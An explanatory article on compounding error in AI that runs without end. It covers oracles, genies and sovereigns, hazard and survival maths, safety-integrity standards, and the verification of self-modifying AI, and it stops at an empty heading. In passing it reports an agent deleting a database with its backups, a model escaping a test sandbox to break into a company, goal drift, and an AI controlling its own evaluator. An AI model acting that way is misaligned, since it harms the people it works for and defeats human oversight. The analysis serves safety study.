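# Compounding error in autonomous AI that runs without end

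## Background: AI that finishes a task and AI that runs without end

Compounding error is the build-up of risk in a system that makes one decision after another. Even a machine that almost never goes wrong on a single decision will probably go wrong somewhere if it makes enough of them. In AI safety, the idea matters most for an AI that has lasting authority over something important, that no person can overrule, and whose work has no end date. Nobody has yet built such an AI. Some researchers hold that it would eventually fail disastrously, however careful its designers. Others reply that this conclusion depends on assumptions about errors that may not hold for a capable machine.

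### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which deals with machines far more capable than people. Chapter 10 sorts these machines into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-term. The chapter also covers tools, which are software without goals of their own. Even simple devices can fit a caste. *Superintelligence 15* (Katja Grace, 2014), a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, repeats Bostrom's remark that a pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle within arithmetic.

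Each kind of AI could be used in medicine. An oracle asked which of several drug candidates is most likely to damage the liver would name one. A genie told to design a vaccine against one strain of influenza would work until it had a formula and a manufacturing recipe, and its task would be finished when it delivered them. A sovereign running a country's health policy would never finish. It would buy vaccines, set hospital budgets and decide where clinics should open, then do all this again the next year in a country that its earlier decisions had changed.

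Bostrom does not think the castes differ much in what they could ultimately do, since each could more or less imitate the others. An oracle that tells an obedient health minister every morning what to do next is in effect running health policy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, argues more sharply that a question-answerer that interacts with a lasting world is still an agent, whose actions are text. Even the bare goal of predicting accurately gives it an incentive to make the world, and its users' questions, more predictable. Restricting an AI to words therefore does not limit what it does over time.

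Bostrom admits that the difference between genies and sovereigns is also small. Grace suggests distinguishing them by oversight, meaning how much ongoing say people have in what the AI does. By that measure, an AI that worked in an office and made all its own decisions would be a sovereign, even if it never conquered anything. One reader of the guide proposed automated trading systems as present-day examples of sovereigns and industrial robots as examples of genies.

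The trading system buys and sells all day with nobody approving the trades, but its owner can switch it off, the exchange can halt the market, and the money it loses can usually be replaced. Autonomy alone therefore does not produce the worry about compounding error. The worry arises when an AI runs without end and could make errors that nobody can put right. Autonomy does not rule out supervision either, because an AI acting on its own judgement might decide that it ought to defer to people. So a sovereign AI is one that acts on its own judgement under an open-ended mandate, with no task that ends its work. Whether anybody outside can correct it is a separate question.

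### What it takes for a task to end

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives a stricter account of the genie. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. A task-based AGI follows a series of orders from people, each limited in scope. An order is limited if some bounded amount of effort and resources is enough to fulfil it, after which the work is complete.

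This condition applies to the AI's preferences as well as to the wording of the order. If the vaccine designer rates its vaccine slightly more finished after every test, it always has a reason to run another test and to acquire another laboratory to run it in, so the job never ends. To avoid this, the AI's preference for the finished state must not keep rising as it spends more effort. In Arbital's example, an AI ordered to paint one car pink does so and does not go on to fill the universe with pink cars. Health policy could not meet the condition however the order was worded, because a population's health can always improve and can always get worse again.

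A task-limited AI completes bounded jobs and stops after each one. Arbital treats oracles as one of several subtypes of task-limited AI, while Bostrom puts them in a separate caste. Arbital's argument for preferring task-limited AI to sovereigns is that it might be easier to make safe, partly because people can answer its questions as it works.

The boundary between the two kinds of AI blurs when the AI consults people less often. In an unresolved discussion under the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a machine halfway between them. It resembles a genie that consults its user before and during each job, but it asks the real user only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the user would have replied. Christiano argued that this machine would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the original genie would have failed too. Eliezer Yudkowsky,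 one of the founders of alignment research, thought that a cautious genie that simply made the burrito it was told to make would probably be a lot easier to build than one that could predict people well enough.

Whoever is right, a genie can gradually turn into a sovereign, as the halfway machine illustrates. Each time it consults people less often, it makes more decisions in a row that no person looks at, and no single reduction marks the change from one kind to the other. There are ordinary reasons to keep reducing consultation. Christiano expected that involving a human in every medium-sized decision would rapidly become impractical. Grace notes that a daily check-in might be a small burden, while approving every internal allocation of resources could make things very slow. She adds that overseen AIs might lose out to more autonomous ones, especially if the oversight mostly guards against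 unlikely disasters.

### The claim

The disputed claim is that an AI that works without end, and that nobody outside can correct, will almost certainly fail in the long run. If each decision carries even a small chance of irreparable harm, then over an unlimited operating period (the time a system runs, or the number of decisions it makes, before it stops or is replaced) such harm becomes nearly certain. The AI's goals may also shift a little at a time, and with nothing to push them back, the shifts accumulate. Human supervisors might notice and repair either problem, but in this case nobody can.

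Yudkowsky gave an early statement of the argument, and others have since restated it in more sweeping terms. In 2024 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that AI developers were in effect promising a "perpetual safety device", and compared this to promising perpetual motion. The essay *Designing for perpetual control* opens with that remark and argues that a machine that keeps learning keeps moving into new states. If only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe, it will presumably leave the safe ones given enough time.

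Much depends on that "if", because the essay assumes the tiny fraction and does not measure it. The comparison with physics is also looser than it sounds. A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy from its first day, whereas an AI that ran a health service safely for two centuries would violate no such law. The essay concedes that no machine runs for ever and treats the perpetual learner as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine of thermodynamics. The impossibility claim therefore becomes a question of how fast the risk builds and over how long a run.

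A reader of the essay objected that humanity also looks like a perpetual learning machine with no supervisor, so the same logic applies to it. This changes what one should compare the AI's risk with, since risk also accumulates in a world without the AI, but it doesn't make the AI safer.

### Mistake, drift and a wrong start

Suppose the AI in charge of health policy closes several rural clinics, and people die as a result. It may have misread a table of patient numbers once while pursuing exactly what its designers wanted, which is an isolated mistake. It may have started out pursuing health and found, year after year, that saving money paid for more of it, until saving money became the goal. This is goal drift. Or its designers may have told it at the outset to minimise deaths in hospital, a goal that closing clinics can serve because people who die at home are not counted. This is an initial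 error in the goal. All three look the same from a village that has lost its clinic.

An isolated mistake is not necessarily a small one. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an AI agent that ran into a snag during a routine task at a company in April, tried to get round it, and ended up deleting the company's database along with all the backups. One bad episode was enough, and it took the usual means of recovery with it. (Their "genie" is the one from folklore, which grants a wish as worded and not as meant. Bostrom's is any AI that waits for the next command, and it might follow intentions perfectly well.)

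Goal drift is a system's gradual movement away from the goal people gave it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied it in AI agents, and one of its test environments shows how drift differs from an initial error. Language models managed the queue in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to see insured patients before uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and the deaths of waiting patients then put pressure on the models to prioritize by severity of illness instead. The researchers measured drift by counting pairs of patients who were out of order under the insurance rule. An agent that followed the rule while critical patients died would therefore score zero, and one that switched to treating the sickest first would count as drifting. Most people would say the error was in the instructions from the start, but a drift score measures only distance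 from the assigned goal, not whether that goal was good.

For their main experiments, Menon and colleagues also measured how far the agent had strayed at each moment, rather than a running total, so an agent that strays and then comes back returns to a score of zero. The long-run argument concerns agents that stray and do not come back.

Each fault needs a different repair. After a mistake, somebody can try to reverse the decision, for example by reopening the clinics. The repair for drift is a reset, which returns the system to an earlier, tested state and discards what it has accumulated since. A reset does not fix an initial error, because the earlier state contains the same wrong goal.

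Time also affects these three problems differently. A wrong starting goal is present on the first day, so testers have at least a chance of finding it before launch. A longer run does not make a wrong starting goal more likely, but it gives the goal longer to do damage. Mistakes accumulate as the AI makes more decisions, and drift can go further the longer nobody checks, so these two problems matter most in an argument about running without end.

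### Risk over time, in words

An irrecoverable failure is an error whose harm neither the system nor anyone else can undo. People discussing long-running AI often confuse two measures of this risk. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step, or the next year, given no failure so far. The survival probability is the chance that no irrecoverable failure has happened up to a given point. Life insurers use both. The chance that a woman who has reached seventy dies before seventy-one is a hazard rate, and the chance that a newborn girl lives to seventy is a survival probability.

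Even if a machine's hazard rate stays low and constant, its probability of surviving to a given date falls towards zero as that date moves further out. A machine that has run for twenty years can therefore be as safe today as it ever was and still be very likely to fail one day. Much of the dispute is about what happens if the hazard rate changes.

External correction is the detection and repair of an error by someone or something that the system does not control. Auditors who find a fault but cannot repair it do not provide external correction, and neither does a minister who could repair it but never hears of it. A review board does not provide it either if the AI appoints its members and writes its briefings, because the AI then controls the board.

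Good-faith oversight may not be enough either. Bostrom suggests that a genie or a sovereign could describe what it is about to do, so that people can object in time. Grace doubts that this helps much when the AI is mistaken about what people value. The future is too large to describe in full, so the AI has to choose which features to mention. It will mention those it suspects might bother somebody and leave out any it wrongly believes are harmless. If outside correction fails, the system, its copies or its successors would have to correct the errors themselves, and how far such self-correction can replace outside correction is contested.

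### What there is to go on

No sovereign AI with this sort of authority exists, and at least one leading developer has written rules that call for what Bostrom terms genies instead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires a model working autonomously to stay within a scope that it and the user both understand. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope. Models also may not pursue self-preservation, or the accumulation of computing power and money, as ends in themselves. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

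AI systems do not always follow the rules. Raghavan and Schneier report that in July 2026, during a hacking test in an isolated environment, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped onto the open internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. That is alarming, but the test was bounded and people found out what had happened. Nobody has observed an AI making consequential decisions for decades with no one able to step in.

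The evidence is therefore indirect. Mathematics can show exactly what follows from an assumed error rate, but not whether the assumption is right. Safety engineers have long estimated rare failures in aircraft and nuclear plants, but nearly all their experience is with machines that people inspect, repair and can switch off. Experiments on today's agents are the closest evidence, but they are very short, covering about as many decisions as a health ministry makes in a morning. In the main experiments of Menon and colleagues, models managed a fictional hedge fund for 30 simulated steps, and in the handover tests another model then continued for 10 more.

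## Defining a failure and calculating the total risk at a constant error rate

An AI that runs a country's health policy might make 1,000 high-stakes decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irrecoverable failure. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to work out how long the system will probably last once we have defined what counts as a failure, whether the one-in-a-million chance applies to a decision, an hour or a task, and how long the system has to run. Different choices on these points can give very different total risks for the same system.

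### Which errors count

The calculation counts only irrecoverable failures, and most errors are recoverable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes the failures of AI agents as mostly benign, with a few catastrophic. The health AI would waste some of the country's money by ordering too many flu vaccines. But if it lets farmers put the last effective antibiotic into animal feed and resistant bacteria spread, withdrawing the permission does not make the drug work again.

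Whether anyone can undo an error depends partly on the system around it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, grades their actions from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to reverse. Reading a file scores 0, deleting something that can be restored scores 0.70, a committed financial transaction scores 0.90 and a permanent deletion scores 1. These are default scores, and whoever deploys the agent should change them if backups or approval steps make an action easier or harder to reverse. The database deletion that Raghavan and Schneier describe would have scored lower if the backups had survived.

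So the error rate p, the chance that one decision causes an irrecoverable failure, depends on the AI's circumstances as well as its judgement. If a parliament can reopen a clinic that the AI wrongly closed, the mistake is recoverable. If the AI alone controls the clinics and believes the closure was right, the same decision may never be reversed. Removing outside correction can therefore raise p even if the AI's judgement stays as good.

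The definition of an irrecoverable failure needs a threshold of scale as well as irreversibility. Without one, every avoidable death would count as a failure, and any national health system would fail within days. In the running example, a failure means irreversible harm to the country as a whole, such as the loss of the antibiotic. A different threshold would be reasonable, but it would need a different p.

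### Per decision or per hour

Safety engineers faced the question of units long ago. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic safety systems, has one measure for systems that act on demand and another for systems in continuous use. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reprints the IEC's explanation, gives an example of each. Anti-lock braking acts on demand because it has no effect on the car until it is needed. An aircraft's fly-by-wire controls are in continuous use because the flight computers adjust the control surfaces all the time.

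Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that an on-demand system can be broken for months without hurting anyone. The useful number for such a system is the probability that it is broken when needed. In a continuously running system, a dangerous failure may lead straight to an accident, so the useful number is how often it fails, which engineers state per hour.

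The standard sorts both measures into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the two tables. On demand, level 1 allows a failure probability just under one in ten, and level 4 just under one in 10,000. In continuous use, level 1 allows just under one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 just under one per 100 million. There is also a limit on how good a claim engineers may make for a single system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, puts it at one failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours. (Voting on that edition closed at the IEC on 13 November 2026, and the edition in print is still the one from 2010.)

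At one failure per million decisions and about 42 decisions an hour, the health AI has about a 4.2 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, or one failure per 24,000 hours on average. This hourly rate is more than four times the maximum for level 1, the weakest level in the standard's continuous table, even though the AI's failure rate per decision is ten times lower than the lowest rate the standard allows a system to claim for on-demand use.

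The continuous table is the right one. The IEC draws the line between low demand and high demand at one demand a year, and the AI passes that limit in its first three minutes. The on-demand figure is also a poor fit because, according to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation*, it measures the share of time a system is unavailable, while the worry about a decision-maker is that it will respond and do the wrong thing. The per-hour measure avoids this mismatch because it is the same as the failure rate of a system that fails at random at a constant rate. The comparison still gives only a sense of scale, since IEC 61508 covers functions such as shutting a valve when pressure rises, which are not much like deciding health policy.

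Converting a failure probability per decision into a failure rate per hour requires knowing how often the system makes decisions. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the rule for low-demand systems: multiply the rate of demands by the probability of failure on each demand. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* shows the effect of the demand rate using a safety function that fails once in every ten demands. With one demand a year, an accident happens about once a decade, while with one demand an hour, it happens about once per shift, even though the function is equally reliable in both cases.

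Some equipment has to keep running after it starts, which requires a separate measure. For a fire pump, Lundteigen and Rausand recommend using both the probability that it fails on demand and the probability that it survives a specified running time, since a pump that starts and then stops after five minutes will not put out the fire. An AI with an open-ended mandate is like a pump that has already started, but it has no specified running time.

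### Survival after n decisions

The chance that the AI's first decision causes no irrecoverable failure is 1 − p, which here is 0.999999. If the first goes well, the second has the same chance of going well, so the chance that both do is (1 − p) × (1 − p). Carrying on in the same way, the survival probability after n decisions is

S(n) = (1 − p)^n

The formula supposes that p never changes, whatever has happened before, and real errors may not be so obliging.

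Multiplying 0.999999 by itself hundreds of thousands of times is tedious, but there is a shortcut. For small p, the number 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With p at one in a million the two differ by about half a trillionth. Raising both to the power n gives

S(n) ≈ e^(−pn)

Even over a century of the AI's decisions, the shortcut is off by less than two parts in 100,000. It also shows that the survival probability depends only on the product pn, so doubling the number of decisions while halving the error rate leaves that probability unchanged.

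In its first year the AI makes 365,000 decisions, so pn is 0.365 and the survival probability is 69%. The survival probability falls to one half when pn equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the half-life is 0.693/p decisions. For the health AI that is about 693,000 decisions, or 693 days. The survival probability is 2.6% after ten years and about one in seven quadrillion after a century.

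The average time to the first failure is 1/p decisions, or 1,000 days, which is longer than the half-life because a few systems last a very long time. This average is misleading when quoted alone, because about 63% of such systems would fail before reaching it. An error rate of one in a million gives only a 37% chance of a million safe decisions, though people sometimes hear it as a promise of that many.

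A constant error rate also means that the AI's chance of failing in the next day doesn't depend on how long it has already run. If it has survived 693 days, its chance of surviving another 693 is still one half. Radioactive atoms behave this way, and Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same model to AI agents. His data came from the research organisation METR, which measures an agent's time horizon, meaning how long people need for the tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. If the error rate is constant, the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can manage one day's work may not manage two. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

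Ord (2026) no longer assumes a constant error rate for these agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao (2026), however, argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves cannot show whether an agent's rate falls during a task. For the health AI, the constant rate is an assumption.

In Ord's model, an agent has a 99% chance of success for only about one seventieth of its half-life. The health AI has a 99.9% chance of getting through its first day and a 99% chance of getting through its first ten days. Someone who watched it for a week and saw no failure would learn very little about its chances of lasting a decade.

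### Turning the formula into a budget

A designer can instead choose how long the system must run and how much total risk is acceptable, then calculate the highest error rate that allows both. For a 99% chance of survival, pn must be no more than 0.01005 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.99), so the error rate must be no more than 0.01005/n. The 1% risk has to cover every decision the system will ever make.

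| Operating period | Decisions | Survival at one failure per million decisions | Error rate needed for 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One year | 365,000 | 69% | 2.75 in 100 million |
| Ten years | 3.65 million | 2.6% | 2.75 in a billion |
| A century | 36.5 million | practically zero | 2.75 in ten billion |
| A million years | 365 billion | practically zero | 2.75 in 100 trillion |

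To have a 99% chance of going a century without a dangerous failure, the health AI would have to be about 3,600 times more reliable than it is. It could have at most about 1.1 dangerous failures per 100 million hours, a rate slightly too high for level 4 in the continuous table. Engineers do claim failure rates about that low, but for much narrower functions. It is harder to say whether any test could support such a claim for a general decision-maker.

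A 99% chance of lasting a million years requires an error rate one ten-thousandth of the rate needed for a century. That is nearly 900 times stricter than the strictest claim IEC 61508 allows, which is one failure in a billion hours. The IEC's draft describes this limit as what engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems, so a much more capable machine might beat it. A system that exactly met the limit would have a 99% chance of surviving for only about 1,150 years.

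No constant error rate above zero is low enough for an unlimited operating period. However small the error rate p is, the survival probability falls to about one half after 0.693/p decisions and below one in a thousand after ten times as many. It avoids approaching zero only if the error rate is exactly zero or keeps falling fast enough, and this calculation gives no reason to expect either.

The faster a system makes decisions, the sooner it uses up the budget. If a thousand copies of the health AI each made 1,000 decisions a day at the same error rate, the group's half-life would still be 693,000 decisions, but they would reach it in under 17 hours. Anyone who sets an operating period in years therefore has to fix the pace of decisions too, or state the period as a number of decisions.

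### How the sums go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to count every slip as a catastrophe. This happens in a popular argument about language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the argument goes, a text of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of being correct, which shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. A 1% slip rate would give a 1,000-token answer about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that a model can usually slip on a single token and still stay on the subject. In their view, the reliability of a long text depends on a few decision points. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens could ruin the answer, the same 1% slip rate would give it a 61% chance of being right.

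The reply is a good one, and it applies to anyone who puts the health AI's rate of typing errors into the formula. A suspiciously large p is a sign of this mistake. An error rate of one in a hundred almost certainly comes from a benchmark or a log of ordinary slips, and the next question is how many of those slips did irreparable harm. But the reply works by making n smaller, and for a written answer n may stop growing altogether, because an answer has only so many decision points. The health AI's n keeps growing, because its 1,000 decisions a day already include only the high-stakes ones, and it will make another 1,000 tomorrow.

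Changing units midway through a calculation is harder to spot, because each number can be correct in its original source. METR's time horizons, for example, measure tasks by how long a person would need to do them, so an agent that works ten times faster than a person reaches its half-life ten times sooner by the clock. The failures also differ, because an agent that fails a METR task has usually just not finished a piece of software. Someone who concludes from a 50% time horizon of a few hours that the health AI will cause a national disaster within hours has confused both the unit of time and the kind of failure.

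Error rates can be compared directly only if they use the same unit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists two targets from safety engineering in one table: a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000 for safety integrity level 4, and one catastrophic error per billion flight hours for aviation. The aviation target looks 10,000 times stricter, but the ratio is meaningless because the level 4 figure is per demand and the aviation figure is per hour. (The level 4 range is actually one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.) Writing "per decision" or "per hour" after every rate, and checking that n counts the same thing, prevents this mistake.

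The same check helps when someone divides the work more finely. Describing each of the health AI's decisions as ten smaller ones makes n ten times larger, so p must fall from one in a million to one in ten million. Otherwise, the calculated risk rises tenfold even though the AI is doing the same work.

A system that is certain to fail eventually may take a very long time to do so, though some people read "eventually certain" as "soon". With a constant error rate of one in 100 trillion, failure over an unlimited period is as certain as it is for the health AI, but the half-life is about 190 million years. Saying that a system will certainly fail in the long run is therefore nearly useless without giving a half-life. It can also mislead in the opposite direction, because "in the long run" sounds remote, yet the health AI is more likely than not to fail within two years.

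Finally, the chance of at least one failure differs from the expected harm. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far the harm reaches. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on regulating AI risk, likewise defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. These definitions are sensible, but two systems with the same expected harm can have very different chances of running without a failure.

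Suppose one system fails on average once per million decisions, killing ten people each time, and another fails once per billion decisions, killing 10,000. At 1,000 decisions a day for a century, both have an expected toll of 365 deaths. The first is practically certain to fail at least once in that time, while the second has a 96% chance of never failing. Most people would want to know which system they were getting, but a single figure for "risk" does not distinguish them.

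The product pn is the expected number of failures if the system can fail repeatedly. It is close to the probability of at least one failure only while it is small. The two nearly agree at 0.01, but after a year of the health AI's decisions pn is 0.365 and the probability is 31%. Over a century pn is 36.5, so reading it as the chance of failure gives an impossible risk of 3,650%. For a failure that can happen only once, such as the permanent loss of the country's last effective antibiotic, the expected harm is the probability of at least one failure multiplied by the size of the loss. That expected harm stops growing once failure is practically certain, however much longer the system runs.

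## Checking whether errors are independent and whether their rate falls

The health AI's half-life of 693 days assumes that its error rate stays at one in a million whatever happens. Yudkowsky explicitly made a similar assumption in a 2012 LessWrong comment about an AI that rewrites its own code. He supposed that each rewrite has a "conditionally independent" chance of corrupting the AI's goals, meaning that the next rewrite carries its own chance even if every earlier one went well. Over a billion rewrites, he wrote, any such chance adds up to a probability of about 1.

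"Any" is too strong if the AI rewrites itself only a billion times. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per rewrite, the AI has a 37% chance of keeping its goals intact, and if it is one in a trillion, that rises to 99.9%. Yudkowsky probably did not mean the word literally. In 2013 he said he would accept a 10^−100 chance of failure per rewrite from anybody who could achieve it with statistical methods whose assumptions were true. He doubted that anybody could, because ruling out a failure that rare by testing seemed to need about 10^100 tests.

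Yudkowsky's 2012 comment was a reply to people who favoured rough, "heuristic" safety measures. He thought that somebody who settled for a design with a 40% chance of working would never study it closely enough to see that its chance of failure was near 100%. The two sides disagree about the kind of risk as well as its size. People take the 60% risk of a bad design only once, but the risk of corruption recurs with each of a billion rewrites.

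AI that rewrites itself was hypothetical in 2012 but is less so now. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes AI systems that generate training data and revise their own tools, and some that help improve the procedures for developing their successors. The argument also applies to ordinary decisions, though the health AI could not stop making those, whereas it could stop rewriting itself and keep working.

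### Proof as a way to avoid repeated risks

Yudkowsky's remedy was for the AI to prove each rewrite safe before making it. A computer chip is predictable enough that statements about what a program will do on it can be exact. In 2013 he explained that a theorem is about as reliable as its axioms, and that this reliability hardly drops as more theorems are proved. A billion proved rewrites would therefore share roughly one risk, which is that the axioms are wrong or the designers chose the wrong thing to prove.

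He did not think this would make the AI perfectly safe, and others in the 2012 discussion described some of the remaining risks. A cryptography researcher recalled a theorem in a leading journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Another participant worried about faults in memory chips, where one flipped bit might change the AI's goals. Each step brings a new chance of such a fault, and a proof about the code does not remove that chance.

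For hardware faults, Yudkowsky suggested proving that the program still works if any single instruction goes wrong. Harm would then require two faults in the same rewrite. If one fault has a one-in-a-trillion chance, two independent faults have a chance of one in a trillion trillion, and over a billion rewrites the total chance of harm is about one in a quadrillion. This calculation also assumes independence, and a failing power supply could cause both faults at once.

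An AI that wants proof that its successor is safe has to trust the successor's own proofs. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove as a general rule that whatever it proves is true. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, presented work with Marcello Herreshoff on this obstacle for "tiling" agents, which approve successors much like themselves, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, reports that a basic form of tiling seems to work if the AI proves that safety proofs will exist later, instead of proving safety directly.

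It is unclear how much this matters for real machines. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, its defenders said they did not expect the obstacle to block AI and that the formalism was only a starting point. One commenter doubted that an AI would need to prove its rewrites safe, or could.

Even complete success would reduce only part of the health AI's risk. An AI might be able to prove that a rewrite preserves its decision procedure, but it could not prove that an antibiotic will still work in ten years if farmers are allowed to use it, because that depends on bacteria outside the program. Each of the 1,000 daily decisions would still carry whatever new chance of error it had before.

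### Survival when the hazard falls

In the 2013 discussion, a commenter pointed out that the chance of failure does not have to be negligible at every step if it drops quickly enough. To see how quickly, write h₁ for the hazard at the first step, h₂ for the hazard at the second, and so on. The survival probability after n steps is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

This product is correct even if errors are not independent. Each hazard is conditional on no failure so far, so it includes any information the earlier steps give about the later ones. The argument that eventual failure is nearly certain requires hazards that do not fall, or that fall too slowly to prevent it. Independence matters because it is one reason to expect such hazards.

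A system whose hazards are all below 1 has some chance of surviving forever if and only if those hazards have a finite sum. The sum must be finite because 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), so S(n) is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards so far. If that sum grows without limit, S(n) goes to zero.

If the sum of the hazards is finite, the hazards from some step onwards add up to less than one half. The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so a system that reaches that step has a better than even chance of never failing afterwards. It also has some chance of reaching that step, because only finitely many steps come before it and each has a hazard below 1. The chance of never failing is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

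In the commenter's example, the hazard starts at 0.01 and falls tenfold at each step. The hazards add up to 0.0111…, and the chance of ever failing is about 1.1%. About 90% of that risk comes from the first step.

A hazard that falls as 1/n falls too slowly for a system to run forever. If the first step has a hazard of 1/2 (a hazard of 1 would end the run at once), the survival probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the probability of surviving through the step with hazard 1/n is 1/n. After the step with hazard 1/1000, only about one system in a thousand is still running, and eventually none will be.

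The sum of hazards of 1/n², again starting from n = 2, is finite. The survival probability falls from 3/4 to 2/3 to 5/8 and approaches 1/2. Half of these systems never fail, and most of the others fail within the first few steps.

The finite-sum condition applies only to an unlimited run, so it can mislead anyone interested in a single century. Suppose the health AI's daily hazard starts at 0.1%, as now, and on day d is 0.1% divided by d. The sum of the daily hazards is infinite, so the AI will certainly fail eventually. Yet its risk of failing in the first century is only 1.1%, and its half-life is a number of days with 301 digits. A rate that falls too slowly to meet the condition may still fall quickly enough for any purpose people have.

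### What would make the rate fall

Another participant asked why independent chances of failure would fall at all. People or lesser AIs might in principle solve many problems for the self-modifying AI, given enough time between rewrites. The participant found the amount of help and time required implausible, and thought it absurd that anybody could know either well enough to assign such probabilities. An AI beyond outside correction cannot count on such help anyway.

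One reply compared the AI to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and now grows fairly reliably. It suggested that an AI's goals might become more stable in a similar way. This is weak evidence, because trading partners and rivals put pressure on that economy throughout.

In the 2012 discussion, one commenter proposed a more definite mechanism, in which an AI with growing computing power could spend more of it on checking each new rewrite. The commenter added that something would have to give the AI this habit, and that it could just as easily accept a one-in-ten-billion chance of corruption per rewrite to save computing power. At that rate, the chance of at least one corruption is about 10% over a billion rewrites and 63% over ten billion.

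A program that rewrites itself can be designed to limit its total risk of adopting useless changes. A Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets a fixed error budget, δ, for the whole series of tests. The kth test is allowed an error probability of δ/[k(k+1)]. With a budget of 5%, the first test may wrongly pass a useless change 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These allowances never total more than 5%, so the chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement is at most 5%, even if the attempts are not independent of one another.

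Shrinking the error allowance with each attempt means that each change needs more evidence. For one simple kind of test, Wu and colleagues' formula implies that the millionth attempt needs only about four times as much evidence as the first to detect an improvement of the same size. But later improvements are often smaller, and halving the size of an improvement quadruples the evidence needed. In one of their simulations, which capped the evidence at 512 observations, a weak improvement had a 29% chance of passing at a 5% allowance and less than a 5% chance at the tenth attempt's allowance.

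They also simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the budget, no runs did, but they needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain test with a constant 5% allowance also had no such errors and used fewer evaluations than the budget, so the experiment supports careful confirmation but not the falling schedule in particular.

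The guarantee covers improvement on a chosen score and does not limit catastrophic losses. It also requires that the AI cannot alter the evaluator or the record of the budget. Outside supervisors can protect both, but if the health AI controls its own servers, their protection depends entirely on its own restraint.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether an AI can keep the sum of its error rates finite and still keep improving. The paper considers a gate that classifies proposed changes as safe or unsafe by their features, which partly overlap between the two kinds. If the gate's error rate falls like 1/n² (or any other power of n steep enough for a finite sum), its approval rate for good changes falls so quickly that it approves only finitely many of them. In an example with a million proposals and a limit of 1 on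 the sum of the error rates, the gate would pass at most about 87 out of a million good changes. That limit averages out to the health AI's error rate, so the chance of a million steps without an error is again 37%.

A gate that accepts only changes proven safe does not have this limit. Scrivens's example accepts a change only if it is small enough for a known bound on how fast behaviour can shift to rule out harm, and it could pass about 500,000 of the million. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 tested changes inside the allowed distance were safe. However, the bound was an estimate, and "safe" meant only that the model still predicted text about as well as required, so the test gives little evidence about the model's goals.

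The result does not apply if safe and unsafe changes look completely different or if every possible change is well inside the safe region, and it hardly matters over a hundred steps with a generous budget. A finite sum guarantees only some chance above zero that the system never errs, although Scrivens at one point calls such a system "almost surely safe".

### One hidden flaw

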